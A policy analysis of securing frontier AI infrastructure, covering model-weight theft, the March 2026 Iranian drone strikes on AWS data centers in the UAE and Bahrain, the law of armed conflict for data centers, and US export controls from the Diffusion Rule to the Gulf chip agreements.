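# What an international strategy for securing AI infrastructure would need to cover, and whether any government has one

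## What such a strategy would have to cover

An international strategy for securing AI infrastructure would be a government's plan for protecting the chips, data centers and trained models behind advanced AI, including those in other countries. The question arises partly because the hardware is unevenly spread. In May 2025 the United States had nearly three-quarters of all advanced AI computing clusters, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026). The Amazon-Anthropic cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana, appears to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined. Yet the paper concludes that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and American companies already run some of theirs abroad. Allies and rivals both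 want access to this infrastructure, and some of it is within range of drones.

### The parts, and how each can be lost

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though definitions differ a little. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines it by ability, as a model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on possible AI institutions, defines it mainly by the amount of computing used in training, which a government can measure without testing the model.

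That computing power, usually called compute, consists of specialized chips and the data centers that house them. It is used for training and inference. Training produces a model in the form of a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do it. Inference works better close to users because distance adds delay, while a training run depends far less on location, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

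Much of this happens on rented machines. In cloud computing, a customer specifies the work and a provider carries it out. The Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) lists training data, model weights and outputs among the things the provider stores, so a developer's most valuable file may be in a building that someone else owns.

Model weights are the obvious thing to steal. They represent hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and labor, and a thief can easily use them, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, because the files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, and they are hard to move unnoticed. Physical access makes theft easier. In data centers where several companies lease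 space, an attacker can walk in and plant a spying device, according to an article in Lawfare. Some chips are also worth stealing, and Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are small enough to smuggle.

A developer can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so nobody needs to steal them. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, stress that such a release cannot be recalled if a danger turns up later. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gap between open and closed models at less than a year, while Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, gives an average of three months. On either estimate, guarding a closed model's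 weights keeps its abilities exclusive for less than a year.

A strategy would have to cover physical damage to data centers, including damage that leaves the building standing, since a large cluster goes offline when it loses its cooling, transformers or generators. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East. The strategy would also have to cover loss of access to models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026.

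A strategy would have to treat the destruction of data centers and the theft of model weights as separate risks. Owners learn of a wrecked data center the same day and can rebuild it, but they may not notice stolen weights for months and cannot undo the theft.

### What makes it a strategy

Governments already do many things that bear on these losses, and they could call any of them a "strategy". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, set out a more demanding test in *Combating Terrorism* (2004). After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration published seven national strategies related to terrorism, and a House subcommittee asked what an effective one should contain. GAO found no accepted standard, so it put one together from statutes, commission reports and the literature on planning. By that standard, a strategy should explain its purpose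 and scope, define the problem and its risks, and set goals with priorities, milestones and measures of progress. It should also say what it will cost and where the money will come from, assign roles, and fit with other plans.

A strategy got full marks on a point if it explicitly named every element, however vaguely. Even so, none of the seven fully covered either money or implementation.

Later strategies have shown the same weaknesses. Twenty years later, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) credited the US cybersecurity strategy and its implementation plan with four of the six characteristics, but found no cost estimates and no measures of results. The responsible White House office replied that costing the entire strategy was unrealistic and that budget guidance restricts what it may publish about future years. That defense is partly reasonable, and the lack of a public figure does not prove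 that the money is missing, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) found that the national quantum strategy listed agencies without assigning each one a role.

The most helpful precedent for AI is GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024), on the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption. There was no single strategy, so GAO read documents from the previous eight years together, found three central goals, and called the result an "emerging" national strategy, with nobody in charge of it. A government therefore doesn't need to put everything in one document, but someone has to connect the pieces.

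A strategy also does not need to be long. *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, a commentary by the British think tank RUSI on the five-page US cyber strategy of March 2026, observes that some national strategies are close to action plans with budget lines, while others are long and dwell on elaborate "pillars of action". The US strategy was supposed to come with an action plan, but the plan does not appear to have been released with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy*.

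GAO's list has no separate heading for foreign governments or emergencies, and AI infrastructure needs both. Here, a strategy therefore means a document, or a connected set of documents, that states and ranks aims, names a responsible office, commits money to the work, gives other states a role, and sets out what to do in an emergency. The ranking matters most, because a chip export rule, a security standard for data centers and a communiqué with allies don't form a strategy until someone has decided which takes priority when they conflict.

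### Six requirements

A document could pass that test and still miss half the problem. For AI infrastructure, a strategy has to settle six matters:

1. Where compute abroad goes, and who defends it. A data center in another country is subject to the host state's law, gives the host some leverage over its owner, and may be within reach of the host's enemies. No agreement with the host can guarantee its physical safety, as Brookings observes, and Zelikow and colleagues expect companies to turn to governments for active defense.

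2. Protection of models from theft and copying. No major AI company can keep a sophisticated state from stealing its frontier technology, in Mahmood's judgment. The companies probably cannot fix this alone, since RAND researchers have found that the highest level of security is not feasible without significant government help.

3. Terms on which allies get chips and models. A country that builds its banks or armed forces around a foreign model needs to know when the supplier may withdraw it. An article in Just Security calls for formal agreements among like-minded states to guarantee access and reduce the risk of a cutoff, and says that none exist yet.

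4. What to deny rivals, and how. Chips, rented cloud capacity, chipmaking machines and stolen weights are all routes to a strong model, and closing one of them sends more traffic down the others. Denial also needs a stated purpose, because that determines when it should stop. Anthropic, a developer with a commercial stake in the answer, argues that safety talks with China are likeliest to succeed if democracies hold a clear lead.

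5. Limits on states using frontier models against one another. Everything above concerns who has the models. None of it restrains a government that came by a powerful one lawfully, and its neighbors have to plan around what that government might do.

6. An owner, resources and an incident plan. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) treats continuity of compute as a national security priority, because governments are rapidly building AI into their own vital functions. When a large site fails or someone copies a model's weights, an official has to have the authority to act that day, and the budget to have prepared.

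### Where the list comes from

No published proposal contains all six. Three of the fuller ones, all American, show how the list is put together and how much its contents depend on what an author is worried about.

Mahmood's May 2026 plan for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has four pillars: government awareness of what AI can do, American leadership in building and adopting it, denial of advanced AI to adversaries, and preparation for AI-enabled threats such as new bioweapons. Mahmood refers to rivals throughout but never mentions allies.

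In their Hoover Institution essay, Zelikow and colleagues start instead with the coalition, proposing three circles of cooperation. The smallest would do the most sensitive work, building and testing dangerous capabilities to learn how to defend against them. It would grow out of the partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes, and they warn against automatically extending it to the whole Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which adds Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A larger circle would bring together the countries that supply AI hardware. The United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate that trade outside China, and China could join this circle if it set up its own safety institute. The widest circle would share scientific findings with everybody.

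The third proposal, Rosen and Covino's IAPS memo *After Mythos*, is narrower and much more practical. It responds to Anthropic's disclosure that its Mythos Preview model had cyber abilities too dangerous for public release. The memo makes ten recommendations and assigns most of them to named offices. The National Security Agency would help developers detect threats to their models' weights. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would pool information about AI risks, and a new emergency council would convene once an incident passed a set level of severity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, would get at least $84 million a year.

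| Requirement | Mahmood | Zelikow and colleagues | Rosen and Covino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute abroad and its defense | Nothing | Sets siting aside; a paragraph on defending data centers | Nothing on sites abroad |
| Theft and copying | Secure the whole supply chain | Presumption against releasing frontier weights without independent tests | Standards for high-security data centers; a pilot for secure inference |
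| Allies' terms | Nothing | Allies as partners in defense; a trade of benefits for safeguards, which the authors neither endorse nor reject | Joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute only |
| Denial of rivals | Controls on chips, cloud and chipmaking tools; means to disable foreign projects | Export controls as a possible way to enforce the trade | Stronger export controls as one response to warning signs |
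| Limits on state use | Adversaries must prove they are not threatening American lives | Doubts about arms control; scientific dialogue | Nothing |
| Owner, money, incidents | Crisis plans; no budget or single owner | Civilian institutes in the lead; no sum | Emergency council; a budget for CAISI; no single owner |

The first row has the fewest entries. The Hoover essay states explicitly that its choices about coalition membership are not choices about where to build data centers, though it calls those important too. That was an understandable limit for an essay in December 2024, but the omission is harder to defend in proposals written after the drone strikes of March 2026. The requirement in this row comes from work on where to build, such as the Brookings paper.

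Terms for allies have a similar origin. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) called for a comprehensive "AI diplomacy strategy" that would make the Gulf data center deals part of a wider plan, keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and prevent China from gaining a military advantage from American or allied compute. Even in that proposal, allies are mostly places to put infrastructure. A list of requirements drawn up in Seoul or London would probably start with what happens when the US government changes its policy.

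Limits on how states use AI get the weakest treatment. Mahmood wants adversaries to submit to technical verification, but the plan also asks for tools to track and "potentially disable" foreign AI projects that develop dangerous capabilities. A rival seems unlikely to open its data centers to inspection by a government that had announced it wanted such tools, and the plan offers no American restraint in exchange. Zelikow and colleagues have a more considered objection. Companies still control the technology, governments have not yet worked out how it might threaten them, and the United States and the Soviet Union needed eighteen years and a near-war to reach even their first nuclear agreement. These points are true, but the prospect of such long talks is also a reason to start early.

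### Where the requirements conflict

Giving allies computing power means putting expensive hardware, and often copies of valuable models, in places where the supplier has less control. The case for doing so has become stronger in the United States, where some counties have moratoriums on new data centers and several states are considering them. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) proposes global partnerships as the solution.

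Companies, however, choose sites by speed. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its value, and that a company should be willing to pay double the American price for power to open a year sooner. The United Arab Emirates ranks first among ten countries by that measure.

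War changes the ranking less than one might expect. In the Carnegie Endowment model's short-war scenario, which assumes a six-month delay, more expensive construction and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of capital spending, returns in the Emirates are about 1.7 percent below those in the United States. A prolonged war drops the country to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind. The paper describes these figures as rough, but an investor could accept a 1.7 percent shortfall. The investor's calculation also excludes what a government could lose if someone steals the weights or if its own forces have to defend the site. Those losses fall on the public rather than the investor, which is the best reason for a government to have a siting policy.

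The usual proposal is to decide where computing happens by the type of work. Brookings asks which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and on what conditions, while CNAS would keep frontier training close to home. This helps less than it seems to, because a data center needs a model's weights to answer requests, so running inference abroad still puts the model abroad. Older or weaker models could go to riskier places, but allies will notice which ones they are getting. Using more sites also creates more entry points to guard, though no single strike could then disable most of the capacity.

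Restrictions meant to deny rivals access to AI can also worsen the terms offered to allies, because the restrictions are blunt. The June shutdown affected allies as well as rivals. That month the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argued that restrictions on advanced models were undermining American cybersecurity, and called for a coherent strategy to stay ahead of adversaries while keeping allies on board. CNAS had warned a year earlier that traditional partners might look for computing power from suppliers outside the United States. If they do, the United States will lose customers and some of its ability to restrict anyone's access, since export controls work only while buyers have no other suppliers.

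An ally that gets plenty of chips with few conditions can rent them to a Chinese company, and the export controls will then have accomplished very little. A government can set different terms for each country, so that those accepting strict security rules get firm guarantees while the rest get looser arrangements or older chips. It has to publish enough of these terms for allies to plan around, which means telling some friendly governments that they are in the lower tier.

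## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers, March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states. On March 1 and 2, some of the drones damaged two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, all run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

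### What Iran hit

At 4:51 p.m. local time on March 1, part of AWS's UAE region lost power. AWS first attributed the outage to a "localized power issue", according to notices collected in Pingoru's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). It then said that "objects" had struck a data center and caused "sparks and fire", and about 60 of its services in the region were down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS's Bahrain region began to fail the next morning, which may be why some accounts date the attack to March 2.

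Late on March 2, US time, AWS identified drone strikes as the cause. It said drones had directly hit two facilities in the UAE and another had landed near the one in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), written for the Associated Press, quoted the company's statement, which listed structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the most detailed legal analysis of the strikes, identifies the drones that hit the UAE sites as Shahed 136s.

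Banking, payment and delivery apps and business software failed across the region. AWS at first expected recovery to take "at least a day", but by April 30 the estimate was several months. On March 17 AWS was still rationing storage in the UAE, according to *Major Service Disruption* (2026), a status page from Securiti, a data-privacy company whose UAE services had gone down completely.

Iran also kept attacking. A second part of the Bahrain region failed on March 23, and AWS confirmed a disruption there after drone attacks, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). In early April the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed to have destroyed an Amazon site in Bahrain. The Bahraini interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. The Guard announced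 another strike in July, this time with missiles, but AWS did not confirm it on its status page, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

On September 15, AWS gave up on the data it could not restore, which was everything stored only in Bahrain or only in the part of the UAE region that had failed first. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reports that the company has not said how many customers permanently lost data.

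Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had hit the Bahrain site deliberately, to find out how much such data centers were helping its enemy's armed forces and spies. It is hard to see how a drone strike would reveal that. It is unclear whether the drone narrowly missed the data center or was aimed at something else nearby. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, Fortune, 2026) reports that the US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work. But there is no public evidence that these three buildings did any such work, and Pentagon rules normally require contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on the department's own premises.

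### How a data center fails

*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee 2025), written for the think tank New America, lists five things a data center needs at once: computing hardware, storage, a network, power and cooling. Power comes from the grid through transformers, which lower the voltage. If a transformer fails, batteries typically carry the load until diesel generators start, and the site then runs for as long as it has fuel. The chips turn nearly all of that electricity into heat, which chillers have to release outdoors. If the chillers stop, the halls warm up and the servers shut themselves down to avoid damage, even if nothing has hit them. A site with power and cooling still can't serve anyone without a working fiber link.

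Much of this equipment is outside the server halls, so an attacker can disable a site without hitting the chips. Destroying part of the cooling system can be enough, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times.

The failure also spread through software. One of the three parts of the UAE region kept running normally, but some services there suffered because they depended on the two damaged parts. AWS had to restore its basic storage and database services first, since many of its other products run on them. Meanwhile, it was urging customers to leave the region, but the backup tools they needed for the move were impaired.

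### Why nearby copies did not help

AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", which are isolated from one another but no more than 100 kilometers apart. Signals cross that distance almost instantly, so copies of a database in different zones can stay synchronized. A customer who runs a service in two zones can keep it online through a fire or a transformer fault in one of them.

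If each zone has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month and the failures are independent, a given pair of zones has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing together that month. Independence is a reasonable assumption for accidents but not for an attack, because anyone who can fly a drone into one zone can fly another into the next zone the same night, and has the same reason to do so.

In the UAE, two of the three zones went down together. On March 2, the software company Kong tried to move its services to other zones in Bahrain, but critical AWS services there weren't responding, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). AWS later acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

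Moving to other regions worked much better. Most customers resumed operations there by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to AWS's September update, quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Not every customer is free to do this, because some data must legally stay inside a country. AWS's advice to migrate included a reminder about these "data residency requirements". If a government makes its banks store every copy at home, the same missiles can reach all of them. Allowing an encrypted copy in a friendly country would be a cheap fix, provided the government agrees to it before a war.

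Hardware is the harder problem for AI. A developer can copy model weights to another continent like any other file, but running the model there requires spare chips, which are scarce.

### The defenses and their limits

The Amazon sites were ordinary cloud data centers, and a much bigger target is under construction nearby. Stargate UAE is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and other American companies are building with G42, an Emirati AI firm. It is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus that came out of the Gulf agreements of 2025. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran.

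The Emirates are quietly redesigning the campus, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The original plan put the whole campus on 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. The new one will probably spread the later phases across the country, with some facilities underground and the most sensitive, such as those holding military data, possibly inside mountains. Officials are also including interceptors and jamming equipment in the design, and will probably add blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. G42 says work is going as planned.

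Dispersing data centers forces an attacker to use more drones. But if Iran can reach Abu Dhabi, it can probably reach the rest of the country, so a network of Emirati sites has the same weakness as availability zones, even though its sites are farther apart.

Building data centers underground would protect the server halls but add greatly to construction costs. An underground, nuclear-hardened data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as an ordinary one, according to a bunker developer interviewed for Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. This is one developer's estimate, and building in the Middle East can cost more. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, puts the average construction cost at about $10.7 million per megawatt before chips and servers. If building underground doubled that, it would add roughly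 $11 billion to a 1-gigawatt site, more than a third of Stargate UAE's price. Some cooling equipment would still have to be at the surface to release heat. Spare chillers and generators, kept well apart, may well be a better investment.

Jamming works on drones that rely on radio or satellite signals but does little against those that can steer without them. Those have to be shot down, and large numbers favor the attacker. Suppose a defense stops 95 percent of incoming drones, each independently of the others. If the attacker sends 40, the chance that at least one gets through is 87 percent. Raising the interception rate to 99 percent still leaves a 33 percent chance, and the attacker can try again the next night. Brookings doubts that any of the available measures would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones. Such strikes also deplete scarce air defenses, which is one of the aims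 they serve for Iran, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*.

A data center within easy range of a hostile state can be made harder to disable, but probably not safe. That is a reason to limit it to work that can be moved elsewhere at short notice.

### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives and treats all other objects as civilian. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but the same rule binds them as customary law.

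Just Security applies this to data centers, concluding that a particular building can be a target only if it serves the military or is about to. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon doesn't make its buildings targets. Storing intelligence or running a military AI system in the building would be enough, but having once trained a model there that an army now runs elsewhere would not. On the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must presume that the building is civilian and resolve the doubt before attacking. The Fars statement is therefore damaging to Iran, because the law doesn't permit bombing a building to find out what it is for.

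*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) concludes that the Iranian attacks were likely war crimes. Just Security is more cautious, saying that the strikes were unlawful if the buildings had no current or planned military use, but that the public facts don't establish whether they did. The cautious reading fits the evidence better. Still, the presumption of civilian status required Iran to have good information about military use before striking, and the reason it gave suggests that it had none.

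If an armed force uses part of a data center in a way that meets the test for a military objective, the whole building becomes one, even if civilians use the rest. The attacker must then weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and states disagree about what counts as harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count damage to the civilian servers inside, but the United States and Israel would not, at least when nobody could hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. If the Pentagon had been using the UAE sites, Iran could have cited the American reading of the law to exclude damage to the civilian servers there.

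On either view, harm beyond the building counts only if it is serious, such as injuries to patients when a hospital loses its systems, rather than customers being unable to open a banking app. UNIDIR holds that backups elsewhere have no bearing on whether destroying the building offers a military advantage. Just Security agrees that the advantage remains but treats it as smaller, so less civilian harm would be enough to make an attack excessive.

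States also have a duty to take feasible precautions to shield civilians from attacks, and the obvious one is to keep military computing in separate buildings. South Korea has a dedicated defense data center, and Amazon makes self-contained modular ones for the Pentagon. But according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), separation may not be feasible yet for many companies, because government customers often buy the same commercial services as everyone else. AI adds to the pressure to share data centers. An army can store its files at home, but when seconds matter it wants to run AI models close to the fighting, and the nearest suitable chips may be in a commercial data center.

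Data centers in countries that are not at war could also become targets. The Israeli military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, until Microsoft cut off the unit responsible in 2025. UNIDIR warns that an enemy might feel compelled to strike sites like that, far from the fighting. Iranian news agencies have since published a list of dozens of facilities in the region, including some run by Microsoft and Google, as "enemy technology infrastructure". American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. One was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard, according to the digital rights group SMEX, which would make that strike easier to justify. But the bombings will make it harder for either government to argue that data centers should be off limits.

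### Who has to defend them

AWS had guards, fences, cameras and alarms at its sites to protect against intruders. A company can also pay for concrete, spare chillers and distant backups, but it can't realistically run its own missile defenses over another country's cities.

Defending a data center from air attack falls first to the host state, which controls the airspace. The host may also have a legal duty to protect the company's investment. Investment treaties typically promise "full protection and security", which Hickey and colleagues explain as a duty of due diligence. A company covered by such a treaty could take a careless host to arbitration, although exceptions for national security may defeat the claim. Even a successful claim would bring only compensation, long after the attack. During an attack, a host with too few interceptors has to choose between protecting the data center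 and protecting its airports, power stations and military bases, and the American owner has no say in that decision.

The US military is the remaining candidate to defend the data centers. Its troops are already close to the Stargate site, but their base also draws fire, and interceptors placed beside the server halls would be a lawful target even if the halls were not. In the longer term, Brookings warns, relying on clusters abroad could lead the United States into new commitments to defend them, much as relying on Taiwan's chip factories has tied it to the island's security. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told the Guardian that doubling down on the Middle East might mean "missile defense on data centers". The Pentagon has not yet fully applied Golden Dome, the administration's missile-defense program, to AI data centers even at home, according to Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure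 of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*.

The company could reasonably pay for hardening and remote copies, and the host country could promise air defense in the agreement that allows the site. Washington could say in advance which sites, if any, it would help protect. In April, UNIDIR called for states and companies to settle which of them is responsible for what.

Governments have committed to little since then. The Emirati redesign is the most concrete step, but reports of it rest on anonymous accounts, and Reuters could not establish how close it is to final or what it will cost. The Pentagon's next cloud contract spreads computing across many places so that it keeps working under attack. This protects military users more than the commercial buildings they might share. The US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 created a steering committee on advanced AI, whose responsibilities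 include infrastructure risk. The committee is due to report to Congress by January 2027.

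## The AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf data center agreements

A campus like the one in Abu Dhabi needs American permission because it runs on chips that American companies design. Under US export controls, certain goods, software and technology can't go to foreigners without a government license, which gives the US government a say over which countries host large AI clusters. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a single rule for the whole world. In May the Trump administration dropped the rule and began making agreements with individual countries, starting with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

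### Three groups of countries

The January rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the Diffusion Rule. The bureau, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, thought that sending advanced chips or models anywhere abroad raised the risk of theft, even when the buyer was in an allied country with strong controls of its own. But it didn't want to keep them all at home, because foreign users might find valuable applications that American companies would miss, and American developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead.

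Under the older controls, Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. The bureau therefore required a license to export advanced chips to any buyer in any country, then eased the requirement for buyers it trusted.

The most trusted group consisted of the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of Western Europe. Buyers there faced few limits, though for some purchases they had to promise not to transfer the chips or rent out their computing power outside the group, according to a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Buyers in Macau and in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, could expect a refusal. All other countries were in a middle group, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland. The main control on this group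 was a fixed cap on the number of chips in each country, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Biden White House put the basic cap at the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips per country.

The rule also placed export controls on model weights for the first time. The controls applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform that many operations in about a month. Developers could still publish their weights, so the rule protected only models that developers wanted to keep closed.

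### A company with a million chips

A company could avoid the country caps by becoming a "validated end user", meaning an operator the bureau had vetted in advance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds. A universal operator had to come from the United States or a close partner, and a single approval let it build in any country not under an arms embargo. A national operator could come from the middle group, but its approval covered only specified locations. Its government also needed an arrangement with Washington, so the worldwide rule still left room for bilateral deals.

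Universal operators had to respect three limits, which the rule expressed as shares of their total AI computing power. Suppose an American company owned 1,000,000 identical chips:

- It had to keep at least 50 percent, or 500,000 chips, in the United States.
- It could put at most 25 percent, or 250,000 chips, outside the United States and the 18 close partners.
- It could put at most 7 percent, or 70,000 chips, in any one country outside that group.

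To use its full allowance of 250,000 chips, the company would have to build in at least four middle-group countries, since three could hold only 210,000. It could then put another 250,000 in partner countries such as Britain or Japan before reaching the limit on computing abroad. The limits are shares of the company's total, so its allowance would grow as it bought more chips, but no middle-group country could host more than a small part of its computing.

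In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security required these operators to have no ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of embargoed countries, and to remove advanced Chinese chips and network equipment from their supply chains. They had to report where their controlled chips were twice a year. Their data centers had to meet the security standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server areas could have no windows. Each site needed either roving guards at all hours or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Each site also needed a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, but none of the conditions mentioned an attack from the air.

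The rule also required operators to get permission to train a covered model outside the close partner countries, or to train one anywhere for a customer from outside that group. They could fine-tune a model elsewhere if this took no more than a quarter of the computing used in the original training. They could store weights in a middle-group country only in a secure facility run by a company from the trusted group.

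One condition was meant to slow the theft of model weights by requiring operators to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to them. If someone could extract a full copy through a connection in six months or less, that connection could offer only a few narrow functions, such as answering requests. A one-terabyte file would take six months to leak at about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slower than an old home broadband line. Most useful connections to a model are much faster than that, so the restriction to narrow functions would have applied widely.

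### Why the Trump administration withdrew it

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Shortly before then, the bureau told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. A copy of the regulations kept by the trade-data site CustomsMobile still included the caps on August 26, 2026.

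The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The last objection was reasonable, because the rule split the European Union's single market, placing Germany and France in the top tier and Poland and Portugal in the second.

Another objection is that countries subject to the caps might turn to other suppliers. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, the CNAS report behind the "AI diplomacy" proposal, argues that the caps showed other governments that the United States was willing and able to control their access to computing. China has put close to $100 billion into its chip industry through one state fund alone, so the alternatives CNAS worries about could eventually exist.

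The best-known defense of the rule comes from Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary while the department was writing it. The two argue that tiered access can steer companies toward democracies by making those the easiest places to build. But they concede that a lasting version should perhaps be negotiated with allies. The Biden administration did not attempt negotiations on this scale before publishing the rule in its last week.

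The limits on American companies were also looser than they sound. About three-quarters of the world's advanced clusters were already in the United States, so a requirement to keep half at home would probably not have constrained many companies soon. The caps on countries were tighter and caused most of the resentment. The Trump administration stopped enforcing both the caps and the security conditions for operators, but it could have dropped only the caps, since requiring guards or rate limits doesn't depend on ranking Poland below Spain.

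### The agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states had been preparing to host AI for years. They have energy and capital, and their leaders have long made technology a high priority, according to a 2026 Baker Institute paper. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes that the Biden administration supported that partnership even as it tightened chip controls.

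President Trump announced much bigger plans during a trip to the region in May 2025. The Emirati agreement included the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and American help in importing 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan. The Saudi agreement was a collection of deals between companies, worth more than $80 billion in AI investment in both directions. Nvidia said Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, would buy several hundred thousand chips over five years.

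These numbers are far above what the Diffusion Rule was designed to allow. The Emirates would receive ten times the basic country cap every year, though the rule would have let approved operators exceed that cap. Under the 7 percent limit, a single American company would have needed to own more than 7 million chips to put 500,000 of them in the Emirates.

The chip and power figures are roughly consistent. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025. At that rate, 5 gigawatts could power about 2.5 million chips, or five years of deliveries. Running constantly, the campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, more than 5 percent of the electricity the six Gulf monarchies generated in 2023.

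The licenses covered far fewer chips. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received approval to send the Emirates new chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. That same month the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which is 7 percent of one year's supply under the Emirati plan. American law generally keeps export license applications confidential, so outsiders depend on announcements like these and cannot calculate a reliable total.

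The published terms give little detail on security. The Emirates agreed to align their national security rules with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. They also promised to invest in American data centers at least as large as those in the Emirates. The Commerce Department made its November approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not spell them out in its announcement. These may be stricter than the Diffusion Rule's requirements, and a private agreement can fit a particular site better than a general rule. But a third country that wants the same deal cannot tell what it would have to do.

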